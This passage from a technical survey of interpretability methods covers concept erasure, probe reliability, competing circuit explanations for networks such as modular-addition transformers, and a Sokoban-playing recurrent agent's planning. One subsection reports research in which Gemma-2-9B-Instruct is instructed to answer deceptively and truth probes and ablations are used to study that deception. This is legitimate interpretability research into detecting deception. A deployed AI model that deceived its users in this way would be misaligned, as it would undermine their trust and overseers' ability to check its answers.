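| As many random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, random removal did more damage than iterative projection, so by Elazar and colleagues' own control, the experiment no longer showed that BERT used those properties. The LEACE results do show that BERT used them, but the effects are much smaller. Erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points rather than 85. The damage from erasing coarse parts of speech was also concentrated in particular words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell by 68 points, while accuracy on verbs did not change.

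Because LEACE removes so little, a researcher can apply it at every layer of a model. In LLaMA 7B, erasing part-of-speech information raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder method of erasing parts of speech raised it to 3.24. But in Pythia 6.9B, even LEACE raised the error from 0.64 to 3.57. A model that used only word frequencies, without context, would have an error of 2.66. Losing information about one grammatical property should not make a model worse than that, so the erasure probably also produced unnatural states that disrupted later layers.

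### Erasing the wrong direction

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that erasure based on a probe can remove too much and too little at the same time. They illustrate this with a network that predicts a person's profession from one activation, $m$, and ignores another, $g$, which encodes gender. Ideally, a probe for gender would read only $g$.

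Suppose a probe is trained on four examples with the made-up activations below. A probe that reads only $g$ and one that reads $m + g$ both classify all four correctly. The closest examples are at a distance of 1 from the first probe's boundary and 1.41 from the second's. Common training methods favour the larger distance, so they produce the second probe.

| Gender label | $(m, g)$ | After removing the probe's direction | After LEACE |
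|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| 1 | $(-1, 3)$ | $(-2, 2)$ | $(-1, 1)$ |
| 0 | $(-1, -1)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(-1, 1)$ |
| 0 | $(1, -3)$ | $(2, -2)$ | $(1, -1)$ |

Removing the probe's direction sets $m$ to 0 in two of the four cases, so the network can no longer predict the profession in those cases. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had been using gender. In the other two cases, gender is still readable from the sign of $m$. A second round of projection would remove the only remaining direction. In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that iterative projection destroyed more of the useful features as the correlation between the two properties grew, until the main classifier performed no better than chance.

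LEACE works perfectly in this example because $m$ has the same average for both genders. If it didn't, equalising the averages would alter $m$ as well.

LEACE can also remove too little, because it makes the groups' averages equal, and groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. Suppose a single activation $h$ takes the values 1, 1 and −2 in one group and is always 0 in the other. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing. But two ReLU neurons in the next layer, one with input $h$ and one with input $-h$, can separate the groups completely. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can retain some information. In this example, if we draw one value from each group, the value from the first group is higher two-thirds of the time.

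An erasure has to remove all information about the property and leave other information intact, according to a 2025 analysis by Canby and colleagues, as summarised in *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026). An erasure that has no effect may have been incomplete, and a large effect may come from removing other information too.

### Where the network uses the information

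A property may be easiest to decode in one layer and matter most in another. Probes read parts of speech best from BERT's earlier layers, but *LEACE* found that erasing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time did the most damage at layer 11 of 12.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied networks in which the conclusion depended on where information was erased. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes on the final layer could partly read two other quantities, the nesting depth (correlation with the true values 0.67) and the distance between brackets in the nested structure (0.35).

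Erasing the two main distance directions from the residual stream had no measurable effect, while erasing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Blocking the second layer's attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 97 points, while blocking its attention to a random position lowered it by 1 point. So far, the networks seem to use the attention link rather than the decoded quantities.

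But when Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the vectors that determine where the head attends, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from nearly 1. The erasure in the residual stream may have come too late, after the head had attended to the bracket. The attention experiment also removed 8 to 32 of 64 dimensions, so general damage may explain part of the fall.

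Recurrent networks are harder to test because they may keep copies of the same information. In HRM, a recurrent network that solves Sudoku, Rodrigues and Kang could detect whether a cell broke the rule for its row with 88.3% accuracy from the high-level state and 88.2% from the low-level state. Removing the probe's direction did no more harm than removing a random direction, although zeroing the whole high-level state did a lot of harm. They conclude that the probe directions have no special causal role. That may be right, but each state feeds the other, so a property erased from one could return from the other at the next update. When they used sparse autoencoders instead, ablating the 50 most active latents lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, and ablating 50 random latents lowered it by 3.4.

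Random directions are a weak control on their own, so it helps to also test a task that should not need the property, to separate a specific effect from general damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, removed the direction that separates text from images in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both. Its accuracy on written navigation puzzles fell by 27.6 points, while its accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. They also tested BAGEL and Janus-Pro, two models with separate pathways for interpreting and generating images. Removing a single direction from the generating pathway selectively harmed spatial reasoning, but removing directions from the interpreting pathway did not, even though spatial information could be decoded from it.

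### What a truth probe reads and what the answer needs

A probe's direction combines many features, and the output may depend on only some of them. Tiwari and colleagues separated these features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true. A probe direction $w$ at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.98. In terms of a sparse autoencoder's latents, with strengths $f_i$ and directions $d_i$, the probe's reading is approximately

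$$w\cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

Researchers ranked the 16,384 latents by the size of $w\cdot d_i$, which measures how closely each one aligns with the probe, and then by the gradient of the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 in the two rankings had 12 latents in common, which is more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most latents in each top 100 were not in the other.

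Next, they ablated latents and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Ablating latents that were on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 latents and 27% with 54. Ablating latents that were only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. Yet ablating the probe-only latents changed the probe's reading about five times as much as ablating the shared ones, so a researcher who judged the ablation by the probe would have picked the latents with less effect on the model's answers.

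The gap is narrower in some of their other tests. When they chose the latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, ablating the shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers and ablating the probe-only latents flipped 8.5%. Most flips were also from "True" to "False", including 86 of the 90 in one set. Ablation therefore made the model more inclined to say "False" and did not make it more honest.

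The results show that alignment with a probe is a poor way to choose individual latents, partly because it ignores how strongly each latent is active. They don't show that the probe found an unused direction, since removing the whole direction $w$ flipped 18.1% of answers. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activity into account, 16 latents chosen for their contribution to the probe's reading flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as the whole direction.

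### Pushing an activation along the probe direction

A researcher can also change a property's value, rather than erase it, and check whether the output changes to match. Barez and colleagues explain that this tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour, not whether it is necessary.

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. The network had to predict legal next moves and never saw the board or the rules. Li and colleagues trained probes with a hidden layer to read whether each square was empty, black or white, then tested whether the network used this information.

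1. Run the network on a sequence of moves and read the board with the probes.
2. Choose one square and change its disc to the other colour.
3. Adjust the activation until the probe reports the new colour.
4. Let the remaining layers run, making the same kind of adjustment in later layers.
5. Compare the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

The network's predictions largely followed the altered board, even when no real game could have produced it. This is strong evidence because changing one disc can make several moves legal and others illegal, and general damage would be unlikely to produce the right new set of moves.

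In simpler cases, the researcher adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation, $h' = h + \alpha w$. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this to correct Pythia-1.4B's errors in recalling which task belonged to which entity. They pushed the activation by half its length, away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. In the fully trained model, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same length corrected 21. Pushing towards the known right answer, rather than the probe's, corrected 241.

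Early in training, pushing towards the right answer already corrected 239 of 298 errors, but pushing towards the probe's answer corrected only 56. The later layers could therefore respond to the direction before the probe could reliably choose the right target. A successful push shows only that later layers can respond to a direction, not that they normally do, and a push this large may well activate a hidden pathway.

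### When a probe finds nothing

Later layers may be able to read information that a probe can't, so Elazar and colleagues go too far when they write that a model cannot be using information if a probe for it does no better than chance. Li and colleagues' linear probes did poorly at reading black and white discs from Othello-GPT, which suggested that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues relabelled each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes then worked very well, and adding the probe's direction was enough to change a disc in the network's representation of the board. The network had stored the board in a linear form, but by player rather than by colour.

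A simplified version shows why the first labels failed. Let $s$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is.

| $s$ | $t$ | Disc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Black |
| −1 | −1 | Black |
| 1 | −1 | White |
| −1 | 1 | White |

If all four cases are equally common, the average activation is $(0,0)$ for both black and white discs. By the theorem behind LEACE, no linear probe can then achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, although the product $st$ gives the colour exactly. LEACE would also leave the activations unchanged, so an erasure test would show no effect even in a network that depended on colour.

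More flexible probes can find some information of this kind, but none can prove that a property is absent. *LEACE* notes that, in the worst case, a representation could hold information in an encrypted form that no practical decoder could read.

A null result can also come from too little data. In one test, Ravulapalli and Chadha used probes to look for the outputs of computer programs in the activations of four models. They found no evidence that the probes recovered more than the models' answers showed. But each model had made only 7 to 12 errors, below the minimum of 40 that the researchers had set in advance, so they treat the result as inconclusive.

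Patching can help when a probe fails to find a property. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ only in that property and copy the whole activation from one run into the other. If the output changes to match the run the activation came from, the activation must carry the information in a form that later layers can use.

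## Different explanations that pass the same tests

More than one circuit may pass every ablation and patching test. Two explanations of a network can differ in which components they include, or in the function they assign to the same components, and both can reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly.

Take a made-up network with two inputs, $A$ and $B$, each 0 or 1. It should answer 1 when exactly one input is 1, a function called XOR. It has four neurons,

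$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B), \quad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1), \quad r = \mathrm{ReLU}(A-B), \quad s = \mathrm{ReLU}(B-A),$$

and it answers 1 if $y = p - 2q + r + s$ is above ½.

| $A$, $B$ | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | $s$ | $p-2q$ | $r+s$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

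If we set $r$ and $s$ to zero, every answer stays right, and the remaining circuit computes "at least one, but not both". If we set $p$ and $q$ to zero instead, every answer is still right, but the circuit computes "$A$ without $B$, or $B$ without $A$". Ablating each pair separately and both together would reveal this redundancy.

The meaning of $p$ would still be ambiguous. It stands for "at least one input is 1" if we put the threshold between its values 0 and 1, and for "both inputs are 1" if we put it between 1 and 2. Either reading fits the whole network, because $r$ and $s$ distinguish the inputs that the second reading groups together.

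### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues counted the competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that got every answer right. For each one, they listed the consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, ignoring interpretations that only swapped the labels 0 and 1. They found an average of 536 interpretations per sub-network, or 45,543 in total.

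They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry each algorithm's intermediate variables. They found 159 matches that passed every activation swap, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

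These counts probably overstate the disagreement, since some circuits may differ only by a connection that barely affects the output. But two different algorithms that pass the same swap test do conflict. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that an explanation should be rejected for using one more neuron than another. They leave open whether uniqueness matters. Several explanations may be equally useful for predicting or controlling a network, but they can't all be right about how it reaches its answers.

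### Mappings flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search usually looks for an algorithm's variables by rotating the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

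- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The conditions suggest how such a map can work. Since each activation identifies its input, the map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable from the activation and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the reverse map can produce an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The network then matches the algorithm perfectly, but the map itself performs the algorithm's computation.

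In experiments, flexible maps also fitted networks that could not do the task, which goes beyond the theorem. Sutter and colleagues used the IOI task with an algorithm whose only variable is the order of the names. In Pythia language models with random weights, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Rotations matched almost perfectly only in the fully trained model. This favours rotations, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring them, and rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

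Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare it to an old argument in philosophy that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out any computation. They grant that a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, but deny that every such algorithm explains the network. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried, and a contrived map gives little reason to expect that. Restricting the map to rotations is then a reasonable guess about how networks store information, though it may be wrong for some networks.

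They also write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps. This seems true of only one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on another task, comparing pairs of objects. For the other two, nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. Testing on new inputs was a better safeguard. The map's accuracy was low when the IOI test sentences used names absent from its training data.

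### The clock and the pizza

Different networks can also solve the same task in different ways. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do, so that $10 + 3 = 1$ on a 12-hour clock. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues described a small transformer that seemed to add the way a clock does:

1. Place each number on a circle, 30 degrees per hour. Then 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.
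2. Add the angles. The sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°.
3. Choose the number at that angle, 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks often use another method, which works inside the circle:

1. Place the numbers on the circle as before.
2. Take the midpoint between them. For 10 and 3, it lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge.
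3. Double the angle of the midpoint to get 30°, and choose 1.

The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. The midpoint of 5 and 8 is at 195°, and twice that is 390°, or 30° again. The midpoints for each sum therefore lie on a line through the centre, in a pair of opposite "pizza slices".

The clock has to multiply its inputs, since $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$, and attention can do this. The pizza only needs absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. With $w$ for the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for an answer $c$ are

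$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{pizza: } \big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm is the distance from the centre of the circle to the midpoint between the two numbers, so the algorithm favours its answer less strongly when the numbers are far apart on the circle.

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
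|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza method fails completely on the last sum because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The real networks added modulo 59 and used several circles with different spacings, so two numbers far apart on one circle could be close together on another. In one pizza network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

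On each of that network's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who knew only the clock might have taken 75% as fairly good support. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar overlap on artificial data, where each method's formula explained 81% of the variation in the other's output. A better test is whether the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale where low values indicate the pizza method, and their two main examples scored 0.17 and 0.85.

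*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out a gap in their account of the pizza algorithm. They ran every input to confirm that the neurons double the angle, but didn't work out how the neurons do it.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the networks thought to use the clock algorithm actually use the pizza algorithm. They downloaded the original trained networks and examined the activations of groups of first-layer neurons just before the ReLU. A clock should produce only the rim of a disc, but the activations in both the clock and pizza networks formed a filled disc, as midpoints do. They found nearly the same pattern across hundreds of newly trained networks, and conclude that the clock doesn't arise in practice. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, without first adding their vectors,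 instead kept the two angles separate.

This is strong evidence about the first layer, but the two original networks still differ in how their scores depend on distance. A high value on the distance scale also doesn't prove that a network is a clock. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* scored at least 0.976, but a network that kept the angles separate would presumably score high too. At a more abstract level, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both methods as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical way to identify a number from its remainders. Whether clock and pizza are rival explanations therefore depends partly on how much detail an explanation has to include.

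### Thousands of recurrent networks

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied this variety by training 3,400 simple recurrent networks to store bits, compare two values across a delay, generate a sine wave or keep track of a position. For each version of a task, they trained 50 networks from different random starting weights to about the same performance. They compared the networks' weights, how their hidden states changed over time, and their behaviour on sequences twice as long as those in training.

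| Change | Differences in hidden-state dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Training that reshapes internal features more | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| Larger network | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty for dense or high-dimensional weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

Networks can therefore have very different weights but similar dynamics, so an account of how the hidden state moves may apply to a second network even when an account of individual connections does not. But relying on dynamics alone is risky because, as the second row shows, networks whose dynamics were more alike on the training task behaved less alike on longer sequences. Small networks, which are the easiest to study in full, also varied more than large ones.

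### Many circuits, perhaps one mechanism

Some of the apparent variety among circuits comes from the search process. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one simple task, which was to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D and a later A B C. They used five sets of tokens, four grouped by frequency from rare to common and one mixed, and ran the search three times for each set on each model. Circuits from different frequency bands contained different connections, and circuits for rare tokens were larger. A researcher could easily have concluded that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways.

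When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other bands, the difference disappeared. Connections found in only one band helped on the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked. Even repeated searches within a single band returned different circuits. When several connections can do the same job, small differences in the input can change which ones the search keeps.

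A coarse test can hide this. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. If a head has 100 outgoing connections and the circuit includes one, the test also keeps the other 99. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's connections.

Finding no differences is convincing only if the method could have detected them. To check that theirs could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the circuit search detected the difference. The experiment could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, or differences between token positions or features inside a component. The conclusion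 that there is one mechanism therefore applies only to how whole heads and MLPs connect.

### Comparing an explanation with chance

One statistical remedy is to treat an explanation as a hypothesis and compare its performance with that of a worthless one. In 2024 Shi and colleagues proposed tests of this kind, including a comparison with random circuits. Suppose a researcher draws 99 random circuits of the same size as the proposed one, and the proposed circuit reproduces the network's behaviour better than all of them. If the proposed circuit were also random, it would have only a 1% chance of ranking first among the 100.

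*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also recommends comparisons with untrained networks. The nonlinear maps for IOI would fail this comparison because they fit networks with random weights perfectly. The paper's title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon.

More than one explanation can beat chance, however, so a researcher also has to compare the best available explanations on a test where their predictions differ. For example, both circuits in the made-up XOR network would beat most random circuits, and the clock formula's 75% fit to a pizza network would look high next to a random formula's fit.

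### Whether a circuit makes the same mistakes

A network's errors can help distinguish between explanations that pass the same tests. If a network is usually right, any explanation that predicts the right answers will match its output most of the time, whatever method the explanation describes. Explanations are more likely to differ on which inputs the network gets wrong.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues applied this test in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026). One of their test sets contained 26,000 IOI sentences, of which GPT-2 small got 225 wrong. A circuit that never made a mistake would agree with the model 99.1% of the time and reproduce none of its errors. In their main comparison, the hand-made IOI circuit and three automatically found ones agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The hand-made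 circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors, although it kept 96% of the model's average logit difference.

Much of the missing behaviour lay in attention heads outside the hand-made circuit. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 combinations of head and word position, agreement on errors in the 26,000-sentence set rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Random additions of the same size did less well. Agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points, so the larger circuit lost agreement on about 106 sentences while gaining it on about 137 errors. It accounts for the model's mistakes much better but barely improves overall agreement.

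Models often make errors by narrow margins that a small change can reverse, so a circuit may miss these errors even if it has the right mechanism. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by equally narrow margins. On one set of science questions, a circuit for Llama-3.1-8B preserved 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the narrow ones, compared with 54.9% of errors. On IOI, circuits still did worse on errors than on equally narrow correct answers. Reproducing errors doesn't prove that a circuit is right either. An IOI sentence has only two candidate names, so a circuit can reproduce more errors by favouring the wrong name more often.

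### New inputs and new training runs

Researchers can use new inputs to test whether an explanation describes a general rule or only fits the examples used to find it. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model that judges whether a price falls within a range. If the model uses a general procedure to compare numbers, changing Canadian dollars to Turkish lira should make no difference. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which using linear maps to locate the variables in a model's procedure helped predict when models would succeed on changed versions of a task. The most useful inputs are those for which rival explanations predict different results. For modular addition, these are numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

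New training runs test a broader claim, that networks trained in this way usually arrive at the solution an explanation describes. An explanation that fails on a second network may still be right about the first. *Grokking Can Be Steered* used repeated runs to judge what the main explanation of modular addition had left out. The unexplained part of the networks' output had a correlation of only 0.235 between runs, so there was little sign of a second method that all the networks shared, though one network might still have had a second method of its own.

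In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an explanation without first stating what it is. They change parts of one network that its behaviour doesn't depend on, producing variants that should work in the same way. Then they check whether the second network's activations are as similar to the first network's as the variants' are, allowing for linear transformations. A score near 1 means the test doesn't distinguish the second network from a variant.

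Sun and Toneva tested this method on six hand-written algorithms for checking that a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On IOI, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The method still depends on knowing which parts are safe to change, and for the language models, they relied on published circuits to identify those parts. If those circuits left out something important, as the IOI errors suggest, some variants may not work the same way as the original.

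## A recurrent network that plans moves in Sokoban

Researchers have applied most of these methods to one recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They first studied its behaviour, then used probes and interventions, and later worked out part of its algorithm from the weights.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid with walls around the edge.

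Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the network's design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They trained it by trial and error, with rewards for placing boxes and solving levels and a small penalty for each step. The training was "model-free", which means they gave the network neither a search procedure nor a model for predicting how a move would change the board.

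The design is called DRC(3,3), for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Its core has three recurrent layers, which run in sequence three times before each move, making nine layers of computation per move. Each pass through the three layers is called a tick. The hidden state carries over from one move to the next. In each layer, this state has 32 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. A layer updates its channels with 3×3 kernels, which are grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the values at that square and its eight neighbours. The same kernel applies everywhere on the board.

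With $\odot$ for multiplication square by square, the update is

$$c \leftarrow f\odot c + i\odot j, \qquad h = o\odot\tanh(c),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $c$ is a second memory, the cell state. The kernels compute the four gates $i$, $j$, $f$ and $o$ from the board, the layer below and the layer's own previous hidden state. A final stage turns the last layer's hidden state into a move and an estimate of future reward.

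Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. Their network, DRC, solved 99% of new levels from the standard set. When they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels, it solved about 5% more of them. A simpler recurrent network without the board-shaped state did not benefit from the extra steps. This result doesn't show what DRC computed during those steps.

### Probing for future moves

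If the network plans, its hidden state should contain information about moves it has not yet made. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the direction in which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Both properties could also take the value "never". The researchers obtained the labels by letting the network finish the level and recording what it did.

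The probes were deliberately small, with 160 parameters each. To predict what would happen at a square, a probe read only the 32 cell-state values at that square in one layer. It did far better than a probe on the raw board. Adding the values from the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the information about each square is stored at that square.

Together, the predictions for all squares form a map of arrows, usually showing connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the map came to predict the agent's later moves more accurately. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could read these properties well.

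At the research organisation FAR.AI, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a separately trained DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million parameters in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Making the network stand still for six steps raised its solve rate on medium-difficulty levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. In the levels that it solved only with this extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have the extra time.

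The network also gained planning time by pacing. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, despite the penalty for each step, and most of these cycles began within the first five steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan was worse than usual when a cycle began and improved faster than usual during it. A poor plan has more room to improve, so this alone is weak evidence that the cycles help with planning. A better test replaced each cycle with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves as before for 30 steps or more. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start also removed about 75% of early cycles. However, a probe for whether the agent was in a cycle scored poorly, so the network may have no separate signal for pacing.

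A later experiment suggests that a plan can develop either within one move or over several. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained related Sokoban networks that run through their layers only once per move. They compared a four-layer network with a two-layer one, using the same type of probe as Bush and colleagues. The four-layer network's plan was more complete at first, but the two-layer network's plan caught up over the next few moves, and the two networks performed almost equally well.

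### Changing the plan

The network could contain information about future moves without using it, so both groups edited the hidden state. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route, and the appropriate movement direction to the first square of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

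| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, perhaps because disturbing the short route can be enough to stop the network from taking it, but the probe directions worked much more often. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the network also filled in the rest of the long route on squares they had not edited. This is better evidence of a plan than the change of route alone.

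These were 25 simple designs of each type, repeated in rotated and reflected versions. Taufeeque and colleagues instead intervened in difficult standard levels, with a more precise edit. If $p$ is a probe's direction, $h$ the activation and $\alpha$ the reading they want, the edit is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - h\cdot p).$$

Suppose $p = (3,4)$, $h = (1,3)$ and $\alpha = 30$. The current reading is $h\cdot p = 15$, so it has to rise by 15. Since $\lVert p\rVert^2 = 25$, the edit adds 15/25 of $p$, or $(1.8, 2.4)$. The new activation is $(2.8, 5.4)$, which gives a reading of 30. Adding all of $p$, as Bush and colleagues did, would give 40. If the reading is already 30 or more, the formula leaves the activation unchanged. For the direction probes, the researchers also set the readings for the other directions to zero.

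The table gives each probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. The next column shows how often an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended. In the "best case", an edit counts as a success if any of the three alternative directions works.

| Probe | F1 | Successful edits | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
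| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best case because the network seemed to resist pushes that would obviously make the level unsolvable. The higher best-case figures don't establish that it did, since repeated independent attempts would give similar results. Three attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time, and three with a 7.1% chance each would do so 20% of the time.

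Information about the agent's direction is easy to decode from the network, but editing it has little effect in ordinary levels. There, the agent often moves to push a box, and the plan for the box then seems to determine the agent's direction. Editing the information had a large effect in Bush and colleagues' levels, where the agent first had to walk to the area with the boxes.

### The search for plan values

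Many planning programs give each candidate plan a value and choose the plan with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such values by training probes to predict the network's own estimate of future reward. A probe on the whole board explained 97.7 to 99.7% of the variation in that estimate, depending on the layer. A probe on the average activation over all squares did almost as well, at 95.2 to 99.5%, so the whole-board result is weak evidence that the network assigns values to individual plans.

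The likely reason is that both probes were counting the squares the agent still had to cross. The hidden state marks those squares, and their number almost determines the future reward because every step carries the same penalty. Probes on single squares explained only 41.0 to 79.2%, and the researchers saw no sign that these probes detected the values of competing plans. The network might still represent a value in a form that the probes couldn't detect.

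### Reading the plan from single channels

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden state, but each interpretable feature they found was already carried about as well or better by a single channel. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the FAR.AI group therefore did without decoders and inspected all 96 channels by hand.

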